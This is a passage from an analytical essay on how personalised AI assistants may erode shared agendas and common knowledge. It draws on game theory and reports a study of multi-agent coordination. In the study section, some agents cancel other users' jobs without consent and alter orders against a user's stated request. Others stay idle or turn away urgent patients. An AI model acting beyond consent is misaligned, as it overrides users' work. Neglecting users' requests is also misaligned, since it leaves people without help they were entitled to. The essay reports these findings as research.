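This thought experiment depends on the articles being unreliable as well as personal. Two fans who read different but accurate reports of a match can still agree on the score. Bergstrom and Ogbunu assume the articles are unreliable because they think language models are designed to sound plausible rather than to be accurate, and they expect companies to use them to sell things. That seems too pessimistic about current assistants, since in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test the facts in ChatGPT's answers changed little with the user's politics. The assumption may be more realistic for entertainment, where nobody needs the content to be true.

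In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a future in which even accurate media could leave people with little to talk about. A woman called Maya loves a novelist invented for her alone by an AI system. At lunch, a colleague mentions a documentary about a disaster on Everest. Maya has seen one too, but hers was made for her, and she doesn't ask whether they saw the same film. She turns down a dinner invitation partly because the other guests couldn't have seen anything she has watched. In the evening she chats happily with an AI companion. Sarkar calls such conversations "socially inert" because they don't connect her to anyone else.

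Sarkar also suggests that people's words could slowly change meaning. Maya's assistant rewrites every message she gets in the style she prefers, and does the reverse for her replies. If everyone attaches words to experiences that nobody else has had, this rewriting might let people keep talking without noticing that they no longer understand each other. In the flood town, one resident might use "flood" for a wet cellar and another for a street under water, while their assistants' rewriting hid the difference.

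Neither essay presents any measurements, and Sarkar considers the extreme of personalisation, in which people share no media at all. People often enjoy hearing about a book they haven't read, and Maya could send her colleague the film. Sarkar accepts that private experience also has value, because people need to have lived differently to bring anything of their own to a conversation. People could probably still make small talk if much of their entertainment were personalised, especially if they work together or live on the same street.

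### Big events, old gatekeepers and neglected issues

The most obvious reply to these worries is that large events will still reach everyone. Sarkar concedes that wars, pandemics and economic shocks would appear in even the most private media, and Jokinsky and colleagues found parallel reactions that support this. If each assistant in the earlier example of seventy issues reserved two of its seven places for events that everyone hears about, two households would share about 2.4 issues on average instead of 0.7.

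This is a good answer for emergencies, since people will notice a flooded high street whatever their assistants' settings. But slow, preventable problems most need someone to bring them to people who weren't looking for them. The town needs to build its flood barrier while the flood is still a forecast in a council report.

The old shared agenda also had flaws. A small number of broadcasters and newspapers chose it, and they left out many issues and people. If a local paper never covered tenants' problems, for example, tenants lose little when people stop reading it. Dominant issues also pushed others aside. Camargo and colleagues suggest that the focus on terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, may explain why public health got so few resources. Wagner worries about fragmentation but acknowledges that choice gives citizens back some of the power to set the agenda.

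However, the power that editors lose doesn't necessarily go to citizens. Wagner argues that when people name many different problems, politicians get no clear signal about what the public wants, which may let interest groups decide instead. In *Beyond polarization and priming*, Meirick and Edy (2022) found that between 1975 and 2014, trust in government in the United States tended to be lower when the public agenda was more diverse, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. With assistants, some of the power may go to AI companies, because their default settings influence what people hear about when they haven't asked for anything specific.

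Assistants could also be better than newspapers at finding neglected issues. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect that future agents may anticipate what their users need to know and suggest new things to explore without being asked. An assistant could read every page of the council's papers for each household, which few local newspapers can afford to do. If it counted rent as a personal matter, it could tell the tenant who asked for no local politics that the levy might raise the rent. Assistants could also tell the forty households to ask their neighbours about wet cellars.

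That last suggestion matters most for a shared agenda, because an assistant that only informs its own user does not make the problem public. All thousand households could learn about the barrier from their assistants without any of them telling the council.

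## Why can a group that agrees still fail to act without common knowledge?

Suppose every household in the flood town has read about the barrier, wants it, and will gladly pay its share as long as most others do too. The barrier may still not get built. A household that pays while the others hold back loses its money, so each has to guess what the others will do, while they are guessing about it. Residents who heard the news privately have little basis for that guess. This is a coordination problem, which can arise even when nobody is tempted to let the others pay.

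Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, uses Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes to explain the difference that publicity makes. Everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when a boy shouts it, they all know that everyone else has heard it too, and their deference turns to ridicule. Pinker also describes a halfway state, "reciprocal knowledge", in which two people watch the same event through keyholes. Each can see the other watching, but neither knows that the other has seen them. An assistant could easily put residents in this position by telling each one that the neighbours have read the forecast, without mentioning that the neighbours were told the same thing.

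The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains how David Lewis (1969) avoided requiring people to think an endless chain of thoughts. In his account, the chain consists of things people have *reason* to believe, whether or not they ever think them. A siren gives everyone who hears it a reason to believe that the others hear it, that the others have the same reason, and so on indefinitely.

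Lewis's account also assumes that people know they share background information and standards of reasoning. Otherwise they can't work out what others will conclude from the siren. Steerable assistants could weaken this assumption even when the event is public. If residents ask their assistants what the siren means, and some assistants answer that it is a drill while others advise leaving, residents can no longer infer from the siren what their neighbours will do. Such conflicting answers are unlikely for a siren, but more plausible for something open to interpretation, such as a close council vote.

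### A protest that all eleven people want

Eleven people would like to hold a protest. Each participant gains 4 if at least 8 of the 10 others come and loses 6 if fewer do. Staying at home is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that enough others come, joining is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6 on average, so it is better than staying at home only if *p* is above 0.6.

Each person's assistant decides independently whether to mention the protest, and does so with probability *q*. Suppose everyone who hears about it would join. The chance that at least 8 of the 10 others have heard is then

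*p* = 45*q*⁸(1 − *q*)² + 10*q*⁹(1 − *q*) + *q*¹⁰.

| Chance that each assistant mentions the protest (*q*) | Chance that at least 8 of 10 others have heard (*p*) | Average result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.38 | −2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | +3.3 |

At 0.7, nobody should join, even though all eleven want the protest and most of them know about it. The 0.38 figure is correct only if everyone who has heard comes, so any hesitation lowers it.

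At 0.9, joining makes sense for each person if the others who have heard also join. Joining is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Staying at home is also an equilibrium, because someone who expects the others to stay at home is right to do the same, so better information makes the protest possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A loudspeaker van that comes round 70% of the time, and that everybody hears when it does, would give each person the same 0.7 chance of hearing about the protest as the assistants did. But it would work better because it informs everyone at once, so anyone who hears it knows that all ten others have heard it too. Even so, people could all hear the van and stay at home because they expect the others to.

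Private messages are less of a problem in a large group if people know what share of the group the messages reach. If 80 of 100 other people must come, the chance that enough have heard is above 0.99 when *q* is 0.9 but only about 0.02 when *q* is 0.7, because the share who have heard stays close to *q*. A town of a thousand could therefore coordinate through private briefings if everybody knew that the briefings reached nine households in ten.

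With steerable assistants, however, people may have no idea what *q* is, because it depends on settings they can't see. Suppose someone who has heard about the protest thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. In the group of eleven, *p* is then about 0.49, which is too low to justify joining. A larger group would not help, because the person is now unsure about the assistants in general.

### Why confirmations may not help

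*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that confirming receipt of a message can completely fail to remove the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the game as a story about two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, who want to eat wherever their favourite chef is cooking. The chef is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at restaurant B with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi finds out which. Meeting at the right restaurant is worth 2 to each of them, and meeting at the wrong one is worth 0. Going to A alone is also worth 0, but going to B alone is worth −4.

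If the chef is at B, Lizzi sends Joanna an email. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance, ε, of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Rubinstein proved that however many messages get through, both friends should go to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts with the case where Joanna hears nothing:

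1. If Joanna gets no email, the chef is probably at A, so she goes there.
2. Suppose Lizzi has sent an email and had no confirmation. Either the email got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the email got lost is therefore 1/(2 − ε), or just over half. If it did, Joanna will be at A. Going to B would cost Lizzi 4 more than half the time and gain her at most 2 otherwise, so she goes to A.
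3. Suppose Joanna has confirmed the email and heard nothing more. Her confirmation probably got lost, in which case Lizzi is in the position described in step 2 and goes to A. So Joanna goes to A as well.
4. The same reasoning applies after every further message.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. An example would be a town where every street holds its own meeting about the barrier.

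Confirmations fail in the protest for much the same reason. Suppose *q* is 0.7, and everyone who got the first message has a 0.7 chance of getting a second, which states how many people got the first. People who got only the first message are at most 38% sure that enough others have heard, so they stay at home. People who got both can therefore count only on others who also got both. Even if they learn that all ten others got the first message, they are at most 38% sure that enough of them got the second, so they stay at home too. A third message would not change that.

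Repeating the original news to everyone would work better. If each person has two independent chances of 0.7 to hear the news, they hear it with probability 0.91, and *p* rises to 0.95. But this works only if the failures are random. An assistant that leaves out the protest because its user asked for no politics will leave it out the second time too.

### Near-certainty is often enough

Rubinstein's result is hard to believe as a description of how people behave. After seventeen confirmations, most people in Lizzi's position would surely go to B. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the model is wrong to assume common knowledge that both players are rational. If Joanna thinks it likely enough that Lizzi will go to B whatever the theory recommends, she has good reason to go there too, and they can meet after a few messages.

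Lederman has also argued that people never have full common knowledge, even of things in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Neither can rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to the other, who then couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to the first, and so on down to 100 cm. So they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, although it obviously is. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replies that this reasoning fails if people can rule out some of the heights in advance. But if Lederman is right, people must be coordinating with something less than common knowledge.

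One candidate is *common p-belief*, which the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989. A group has it when everyone believes something with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. This kind of confidence is enough for the protest at *q* = 0.9. Everyone who has heard is 93% sure that enough others have, which is more than the 60% they need, and knows that the others who have heard are equally sure.

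Monderer and Samet's work also suggests that abolishing the confirmations would be a simple remedy for the email game. If Lizzi sends one email and nobody expects a reply, silence doesn't suggest that something went wrong, and she can be almost certain that the email arrived. With a 1% chance of loss, going to B is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 to her, assuming that Joanna goes there if she gets the email. If Joanna gets it, she knows that Lizzi will be there.

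Experimental evidence suggests that people respond to common knowledge without needing an endless chain of "I know that you know that I know." In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), participants could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when they and their partner had common knowledge of the payoffs than when both merely knew them.

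So the objection from near-certainty defeats the claim that groups need perfect common knowledge. In the flood town, private briefings could be enough if they are reliable and residents know they are. They are least likely to be enough when each assistant follows its own user's rules and nobody knows what the other assistants left out.

### Who knows whom

People learn about one another's intentions from friends as well as from broadcasts. The political scientist Michael Chwe has modelled when talking to friends is enough for a group to act. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of four people will join a revolt if at least three people, including themselves, take part. Each person knows how willing their friends are to join and which of those friends talk to each other.

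Suppose the four people are Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, and that Ann and Cal each talk to Ben and Dee, but Ann and Cal don't talk to each other, and neither do Ben and Dee. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dee are all willing, which makes three. But Ben doesn't know whether Dee would join, and Ann doesn't know whether Cal would. As far as Ann can tell, Ben might know of only two willing people, himself and her, so she can't rely on him to act and stays at home. The others reason in the same way, so all four stay at home.

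If Ann, Ben and Cal instead all talk to one another, and Dee talks only to Cal, there are still four friendships. But Ann, Ben and Cal now know that all three of them are willing, and each knows that the others know it, so they revolt.

An assistant that accurately told Ann what Ben and Dee wanted would still leave her in the square, because she would also need to know what Ben and Dee had learned about each other. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) supports the idea that triangles matter. It finds that local clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts know one another, is a strong signal of whether that person can succeed at tasks that need common knowledge. Another strong signal is how often the person connects others who would otherwise be far apart.

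In Chwe's analysis, close friendships work better when a project needs only a few people, because they quickly form triangles of mutual friends. Common knowledge within a small circle is of little use when a project needs many people, so links between acquaintances, which reach further, work better. The flood barrier needs most of a thousand households. If residents ask their assistants the questions they would once have asked an acquaintance at the bus stop, they may lose the links that matter most for the barrier, though nobody has tested this.

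Ceremonies and broadcasts can create common knowledge in much larger groups. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) is mainly about these events, and some of the evidence comes from advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Pinker recounts that Apple launched the Macintosh during the 1984 game with an advertisement that described none of the computer's features. A new kind of computer is a risky purchase unless many others buy it too, and everyone who saw the advertisement knew that tens of millions of people were watching.

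Chwe found that sellers of things people use in public or with others, such as beer, cars and films, advertised more heavily at the Super Bowl than sellers of batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. They also paid more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes, after Chwe controlled as far as possible for audience size and other factors. This evidence is indirect because it shows what advertisers paid for, not what viewers believed about one another. But it suggests that an audience is worth more when its members know about each other.

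### When people can wait and see

In the protest and in Chwe's model, everyone has to decide at the same time. People who can wait for others to act first may need less common knowledge. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, because the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks only once that many have acted.

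A crowd of 100 people might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined. If somebody with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. Somebody who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first crowd was furious and the second content, although their average thresholds differ by only 0.01.

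A cascade like this requires people to find out that others have acted. Suppose everyone in the first crowd except the instigator follows events through an assistant that has a 10% chance of never mentioning the riot. The chain stops at the first person who doesn't hear about it, on average the tenth, even though 90% of the crowd is informed.

That example exaggerates the danger because it has exactly one person at each threshold and no one acts on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, because someone who joins on a whim can fill the gap left by a missing person. Cascades in a real town would probably survive a few uninformative assistants as long as people could see what their neighbours were doing, which is easy with sandbags in front of a house but not with payments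 to the barrier fund.

### Building common ground in conversation

People can also create common ground gradually, by talking in pairs. The simulation by Ye and colleagues shows how the result depends on what happens in each conversation. It has 500 people in a network where each has six contacts on average, many of whom also know one another. There are *m* competing items, such as slang terms, and for each item *k*, person *i* has a certainty *x*ᵢₖ that other people know it. The certainty runs from −1 (sure that they don't) to +1 (sure that they do). At each point in time, the program picks one person at random as the sender and one of that person's contacts, *j*, as the receiver. The conversation then has four steps:

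1. The sender chooses an item, usually one that seems widely known. The probability of choosing item *k* is exp(β*x*ᵢₖ) / Σₗ exp(β*x*ᵢₗ), where a larger β makes the sender more selective.
2. The receiver accepts the item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β*x*ⱼₖ)). In the simulations β is 5, so a receiver with a certainty of 0.5 accepts 92% of the time, and one with a certainty of 0 accepts half the time.
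3. The sender sees the response, *z*, which is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. But with probability ε no response arrives, and the sender treats the silence as a response of γ, which can be anything from −1 (a rejection) to +1 (an acceptance).
4. Both people update their certainties. The sender's becomes (1 − α)*x*ᵢₖ + α*z*, with γ replacing *z* after a silence. A receiver who accepted moves to (1 − α)*x*ⱼₖ + α, and one who rejected doesn't move. The receiver also becomes slightly less certain of every other item *l*, moving to (1 − ασ)*x*ⱼₗ − ασ.

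Ye and colleagues set α, the speed of learning, to 0.2 and σ, the rate of fading, to 0.05. A sender's certainty of 0.5 therefore rises to 0.6 after the sender sees an acceptance. After a silence, it drops to 0.4 if silence is neutral and to 0.2 if silence counts as rejection, even if the receiver accepted the item.

An algorithm then clusters people with similar certainties. People in the same cluster agree about what others know, so each cluster has its own common ground. Ye and colleagues compared two settings, meant to resemble face-to-face conversation, where silence is rare and awkward (ε = 0.1, γ = −1), and online conversation, where half of all responses go unseen and silence means little (ε = 0.5, γ = 0). The table shows the average number of clusters at the end of 100 runs.

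| Competing items | Face-to-face setting | Online setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.17 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 3.77 |
| 16 | 1.42 | 11.2 |

The face-to-face setting usually produces one common ground regardless of how many items compete, while the online setting splits the population further as the number of items grows. The two settings differ both in how often silence occurs and in how people interpret it, so the table alone doesn't show which difference matters more.

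Further runs suggest that how people interpret silence affects the clusters they form. With 16 items, if people treat silence as neutral, there are between 9 and 12 clusters on average whether 10% or 50% of responses are missing. If they treat it as rejection, there is exactly one cluster whenever at least 20% of responses are missing. If they treat it as acceptance and half of the responses are missing, 91% of the population ends up outside every cluster.

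The sender's update explains why. If a share *a* of receivers accept an item, its senders record an average response of (1 − ε)(2*a* − 1) + εγ, where ε is the share of responses that go missing and γ is the value senders give to silence. When half of the responses go missing and silence counts as acceptance, an item that every receiver rejects still scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Its sender never gets a clear signal to drop it, so people go on using items that nobody else recognises. When silence counts as rejection instead, even an item that everyone accepts scores 0. Most items then fall out of use, and the one that remains is one that people keep hearing from others.

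Even when the population converges, it does so slowly. In a run with 16 items, each person takes about 16,000 turns as sender. In one face-to-face run, people were still in separate clusters after 6,000 turns each. These turns do not correspond to days or weeks, but a town that needs a barrier before the autumn rains would be unwise to rely on conversation alone.

Ye and colleagues chose plausible settings for the model but did not measure them in real conversations. The model also has no public announcements, and no person or item has special influence. Although it contains no AI, it helps identify what to look for when an assistant mediates between two people.

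An assistant might raise or lower the number of competing items, *m*. If it rewrites every message in its user's preferred style, more versions of the same idea will circulate. If most people's assistants write similarly, as some of the evidence on AI-written text suggests, fewer will. An assistant might also change ε. One that filters its user's messages could keep replies from reaching the sender, while one that reminds its user to answer would make silence rarer.

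The most worrying change would be to γ. Suppose a resident writes to forty neighbours about the barrier, and their assistants all reply "Thanks, noted" without showing anyone the message. The resident will believe forty people know about it. This has the same effect as treating silence as acceptance, which destroys common ground in the model when there are many competing items. An assistant that said whether its user had read the message would avoid the problem.

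### Sources outside the assistant

Residents will still have sirens, posters, neighbours and digital media, whatever their assistants tell them. In an afterword to *Rational Ritual*, Chwe describes how generating common knowledge has become easier in the digital age. This is a strong objection to the idea that personal assistants will destroy common knowledge altogether.

However, a public source works only while people expect others to follow it. The protest calculation also applies to a newspaper if *q* is the share of residents who still read it. When 95% read it, a reader can be 99% sure that at least 8 of 10 others have seen the front page. When 70% read it, that confidence falls to 38%. A newspaper could therefore stop supporting joint action long before it lost most of its readers, and the remaining readers would notice no change in the paper itself.

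Assistants could also tell users what other users have been told. For example, an assistant could tell a resident that about 900 of the town's 1,000 households have received the same forecast, which would supply much of the information that a private briefing lacks. For this to work as well as an announcement in the town hall, residents would have to trust the number and know that the other households had also received the number. If only some assistants passed it on, residents would be in Lizzi's position, unsure which message got lost.

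## Do groups do worse when each member has a separate agent?

Even if every household in the flood town knows that the others want the barrier, each still gains by leaving the cost to the rest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this problem usually keeps large groups from acting on a common interest. He reasoned that people who will enjoy a benefit whether or not they help provide it have no selfish reason to help. Many political thinkers had assumed instead that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it.

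A ten-player game shows the difficulty. Each player holds 10 euros and can put any amount into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally. If everyone puts in everything, the pot grows from 100 euros to 200 and each player gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If nine put in everything and one keeps their 10 euros, the pot grows from 90 to 180 and each player gets 18, so the one who contributed nothing ends up with 28.

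An agent that aims only to maximize its user's money will correctly advise holding back. A contribution of 10 euros becomes 20 in the pot, but the giver gets only 2 back and loses 8, whatever the others do. Ten honest and competent agents will therefore leave their users with 10 euros each, while a single agent acting for all ten would pay in everything and leave them with 20 each. More information won't change the advice because, unlike the would-be protesters, a player who is certain that the other nine will contribute still gains 8 euros by holding back.

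The problem is worse in larger groups. A contributor gets back 20% of the contribution in a group of ten, but only 0.2% in a town of a thousand. Olson thought small groups could sometimes provide a shared benefit because one member might gain enough from it to do so alone. He thought large groups needed compulsion, such as a tax, or a private reward for contributors, such as the insurance some trade unions offered their members.

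The right advice also depends on what the user cares about. A contribution of 10 euros costs the giver 8 and brings the other nine players 18 between them. Someone who values a euro for another player at more than 44 cents of their own money would want to contribute. In a group of a thousand the threshold is about 50 cents, so group size hardly matters to such a person. A steerable assistant could follow that wish if its user stated it. Olson's argument applies to agents that treat a user's interests as purely financial, and an assistant that has learned about its user mainly from shopping questions might do so.

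### How communities get people to contribute

People contribute more often than Olson's argument predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the survival of public goods, despite the incentives not to contribute, among the things political science has to explain. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected much of the evidence. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described farmers, fishers and herders who had managed shared resources for generations without a central authority or private ownership.

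One of these communities is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. Since 1517, its rules have forbidden residents to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Overgrazing is the same problem as underpaying, because the owner of an extra cow gets all the milk while everyone shares the damage to the grass. The rule is easy to check, since neighbours can see how many cows a household keeps. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have rules that users had helped make, monitors who answered to those users, and penalties that started small.

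Laboratory results are consistent with this. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), Ostrom reported that people in games like the one above typically contribute 40–60% of their money at first. If all ten gave half, each would end up with 15 euros. Contributions fall over successive rounds but rise when players can talk face to face. Many players are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do.

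Personal agents could weaken or strengthen these arrangements. If each household's agent handles payments through a private account, the neighbours can't see who has contributed, and those who haven't don't have to explain why. Agents could instead report every payment to a public list each evening, which would take less work than any monitoring Ostrom described. Steerable assistants might also suit conditional cooperators, since "pay if at least 80% of the others do" is an easy instruction to write, though it is useful only if the agents can find out what the others are doing.

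### Private remedies and public ones

Agents may also reduce the demand for joint action by making it easier for people to manage without it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening service by leaving it (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could afford to lose them because the government covered its losses.

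The flood barrier would cost each household 2,000 euros and save it 5,000 in damage, a gain of 3,000. Suppose a household's assistant finds pumps and watertight doors for 2,500 euros that would prevent 4,500 euros of the damage, a gain of 2,000. If the household doubts that the town will ever build the barrier, the assistant is right to recommend them. But once the household has bought them, the barrier would save it only another 500 euros, less than the 2,000 it would have to pay. If most households follow the same advice, the town votes against the barrier, and each of them ends up 1,000 euros worse off than with the barrier alone.

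Assistants make this kind of exit easier, because they can compare products, find an installer and fill in the forms. But a household with pumps is far better off than one with nothing, and Hirschman also noted that a credible threat to leave can make complaints more effective. Nobody has measured whether people with good assistants complain less to their councils.

### One coordinator or one agent each

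The most direct evidence on separate agents comes from experiments in which AI agents shared something that couldn't satisfy everyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four settings. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In a third, the separate agents couldn't exchange messages. The researchers ran most scenarios 20 times for each arrangement and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in each setting.

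The table gives the results for the two Claude models, with messaging allowed.

| What the users shared | What the percentage measures | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A queue for a software release | Value of changes released, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
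| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| A group order or booking | Runs that honoured one user's particular request | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

Separate agents did worse in every row, but the size of the gap varied widely. The causes also varied, and few had much to do with selfishness.

### A budget that nobody was managing

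The computing budget comes closest to Olson's game. Between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent in charge of a set of overnight jobs, which together need more than the budget allows. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 checks for a product launch, Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, Omar has 40 routine tests, and Rosa has a two-stage build. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. By the scenario's figures, if nobody intervenes, the budget runs out about a third of the way through the night's work, before any job finishes.

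One plan that fits would run all of Nadia's jobs (72 million tokens) and five of Viktor's (27 million) and drop everything else. A coordinator can do this. If each user has a separate agent, Omar's and Rosa's agents would have to give up their users' work to benefit Nadia and Viktor, much as players in the ten-person game would have to give up their money.

Yet Omar had told his agent to drop as many jobs as it needed to, and Rosa had said that Friday would be fine. The users who had to give way had already agreed to it, so the agents could have freed most of the budget without being disloyal to anyone, but many of them did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like Olson's prediction about large groups, although the larger teams faced different scenarios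 and there is no sign that the agents were calculating what they could gain from staying idle. Without messages, teams reached 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

When agents did act, some cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the budget ran out if agents left everyone's jobs alone. A group can therefore score well even when agents have cancelled other users' work without consent.

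The release queue produced a milder version of the same failure. Four users each wanted a repair merged into shared software before a deadline, but the testing machines could not handle all four in time. The coordinator almost always put the most valuable repairs first. Among pairs of repairs that the separate agents merged, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time.

### Patients whose facts were scattered

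In the clinic, urgent patients call a practice that is already fully booked. To fit one in, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that person. Each caller gets a separate agent, so a morning involves 17 to 52 agents.

In half of the 24 scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in different calls. In one, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that an emergency dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. Neither call is urgent alone, but the antibiotic can interfere with warfarin, so he needs the test today.

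For one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents did much worse than the coordinator only when the facts were scattered. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, separate agents succeeded with 92.8% of patients and the coordinator with 96.8%. When the facts were scattered, separate agents succeeded with 56.9% and the coordinator with 92.6%.

When Opus 5's agents failed to book a patient in time, they usually had the information they needed. In 80% of the failures involving patients with scattered facts, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning. The agents tended to offer a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

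Opus 5's agents did worse when they could message one another. On the runs that allow a comparison, they succeeded with 69.5% of patients with messaging and 81.0% without it. Agents without messaging still had the shared calendar and the notes on each patient's record, which every agent could read. So a public record may work better for a group than a large number of private conversations, at least when dozens of agents are busy at once. However, messaging helped GPT-5.6 Terra slightly.

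### Losing your own request

The group booking results count most against the view that separate agents give people more personal control. In these tasks, 4 to 16 users share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them has a particular request. For example, four colleagues have 92 dollars for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the team not to spend its budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him and saying that two plain side dishes will do. An order that follows his note costs 91.90 dollars.

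In this scenario, Darius has his own agent, and no one else's agent has a reason to make him eat badly. Yet across the 25 scenarios of this kind, a coordinator serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents were therefore worse at getting one person what they asked for, which is the job that is supposed to justify having them.

Much of the trouble came from messages arriving late. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the message had reached that agent's working text by the time it ordered in only 47–67%. The final order honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the message had arrived, compared with 19–36% when it had not. In about two thirds to three quarters of runs, an agent also changed the order in a way that went against the request, such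 as by removing an item the user wanted or adding one the user had declined. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Another Claude model made that judgement, and the researchers did not check it against people's opinions.

### Changes that closed the gap

In the clinic, separate agents outperformed the coordinator after the researchers gave every agent three instructions: not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator, and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, compared with 74.2%. This shows that separate agents can do very well at this task, but not that they are better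 than a coordinator with the same instructions, since the coordinator never got them.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped teams use the computing budget better at every team size, even when the leader could only advise. Teams whose leader was told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The comparison again favors the teams, because the leader was told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

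Having a leader made little difference to the group bookings. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and let only a designated agent place the order, 47.4% honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when they changed nothing. A technical check that blocked the order until the agent placing it had read all its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. Written house rules, such as asking before changing someone else's items, helped less. In new runs with those rules, separate Opus 5 agents honoured the request 58% of the time, still far below the coordinator's 88%.

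The remedies fit a pattern found in simulated groups of agents in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026). Changing a group's institutions helped when the group was failing to turn its members' information into something everyone could use. It helped less when nobody could check the signals, or when a more capable agent could have done the same work directly. A more capable agent could perhaps have spotted the patient on warfarin sooner, but even a more capable agent can't take account of a message it hasn't received.

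### Different users, but the same values

Paliskara and colleagues gave their agents different principals, which most earlier experiments did not, but they did not tune the agents to different values. Within a team, all the agents were the same model with much the same general instructions, and they differed in whose request they carried. The clinic agents were even less like personal assistants, because their instructions addressed them as desks at the practice. They resemble receptionists who don't talk to each other more than representatives of patients with rival interests. The researchers also kept only clinic scenarios in which a single Sonnet 5 agent could reach 80%, which ensured that the task was possible but favoured the single-agent arrangement.

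The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every request from the start. Comparing it with several agents that each knew only a part therefore cannot separate the effect of divided loyalty from that of divided information. The results for team leaders partly address this problem. Some of their teams outscored the coordinator even though the leaders did not start with the users' requests, so seeing every request from the start can't have been essential.

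A cleaner experiment would show every request to every agent and change only whom each agent serves. If the gap disappeared, the remedy would be to share information better. If it remained, researchers could vary the agents' instructions, telling some to defend their users' jobs no matter what and others that their users were happy to give way. The clinic result suggests that such differences would matter, because the remedy there depended on every agent accepting the same three instructions. Users who can steer their own agents may delete the instruction to give up a routine appointment for somebody sicker.

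### Matching without talking

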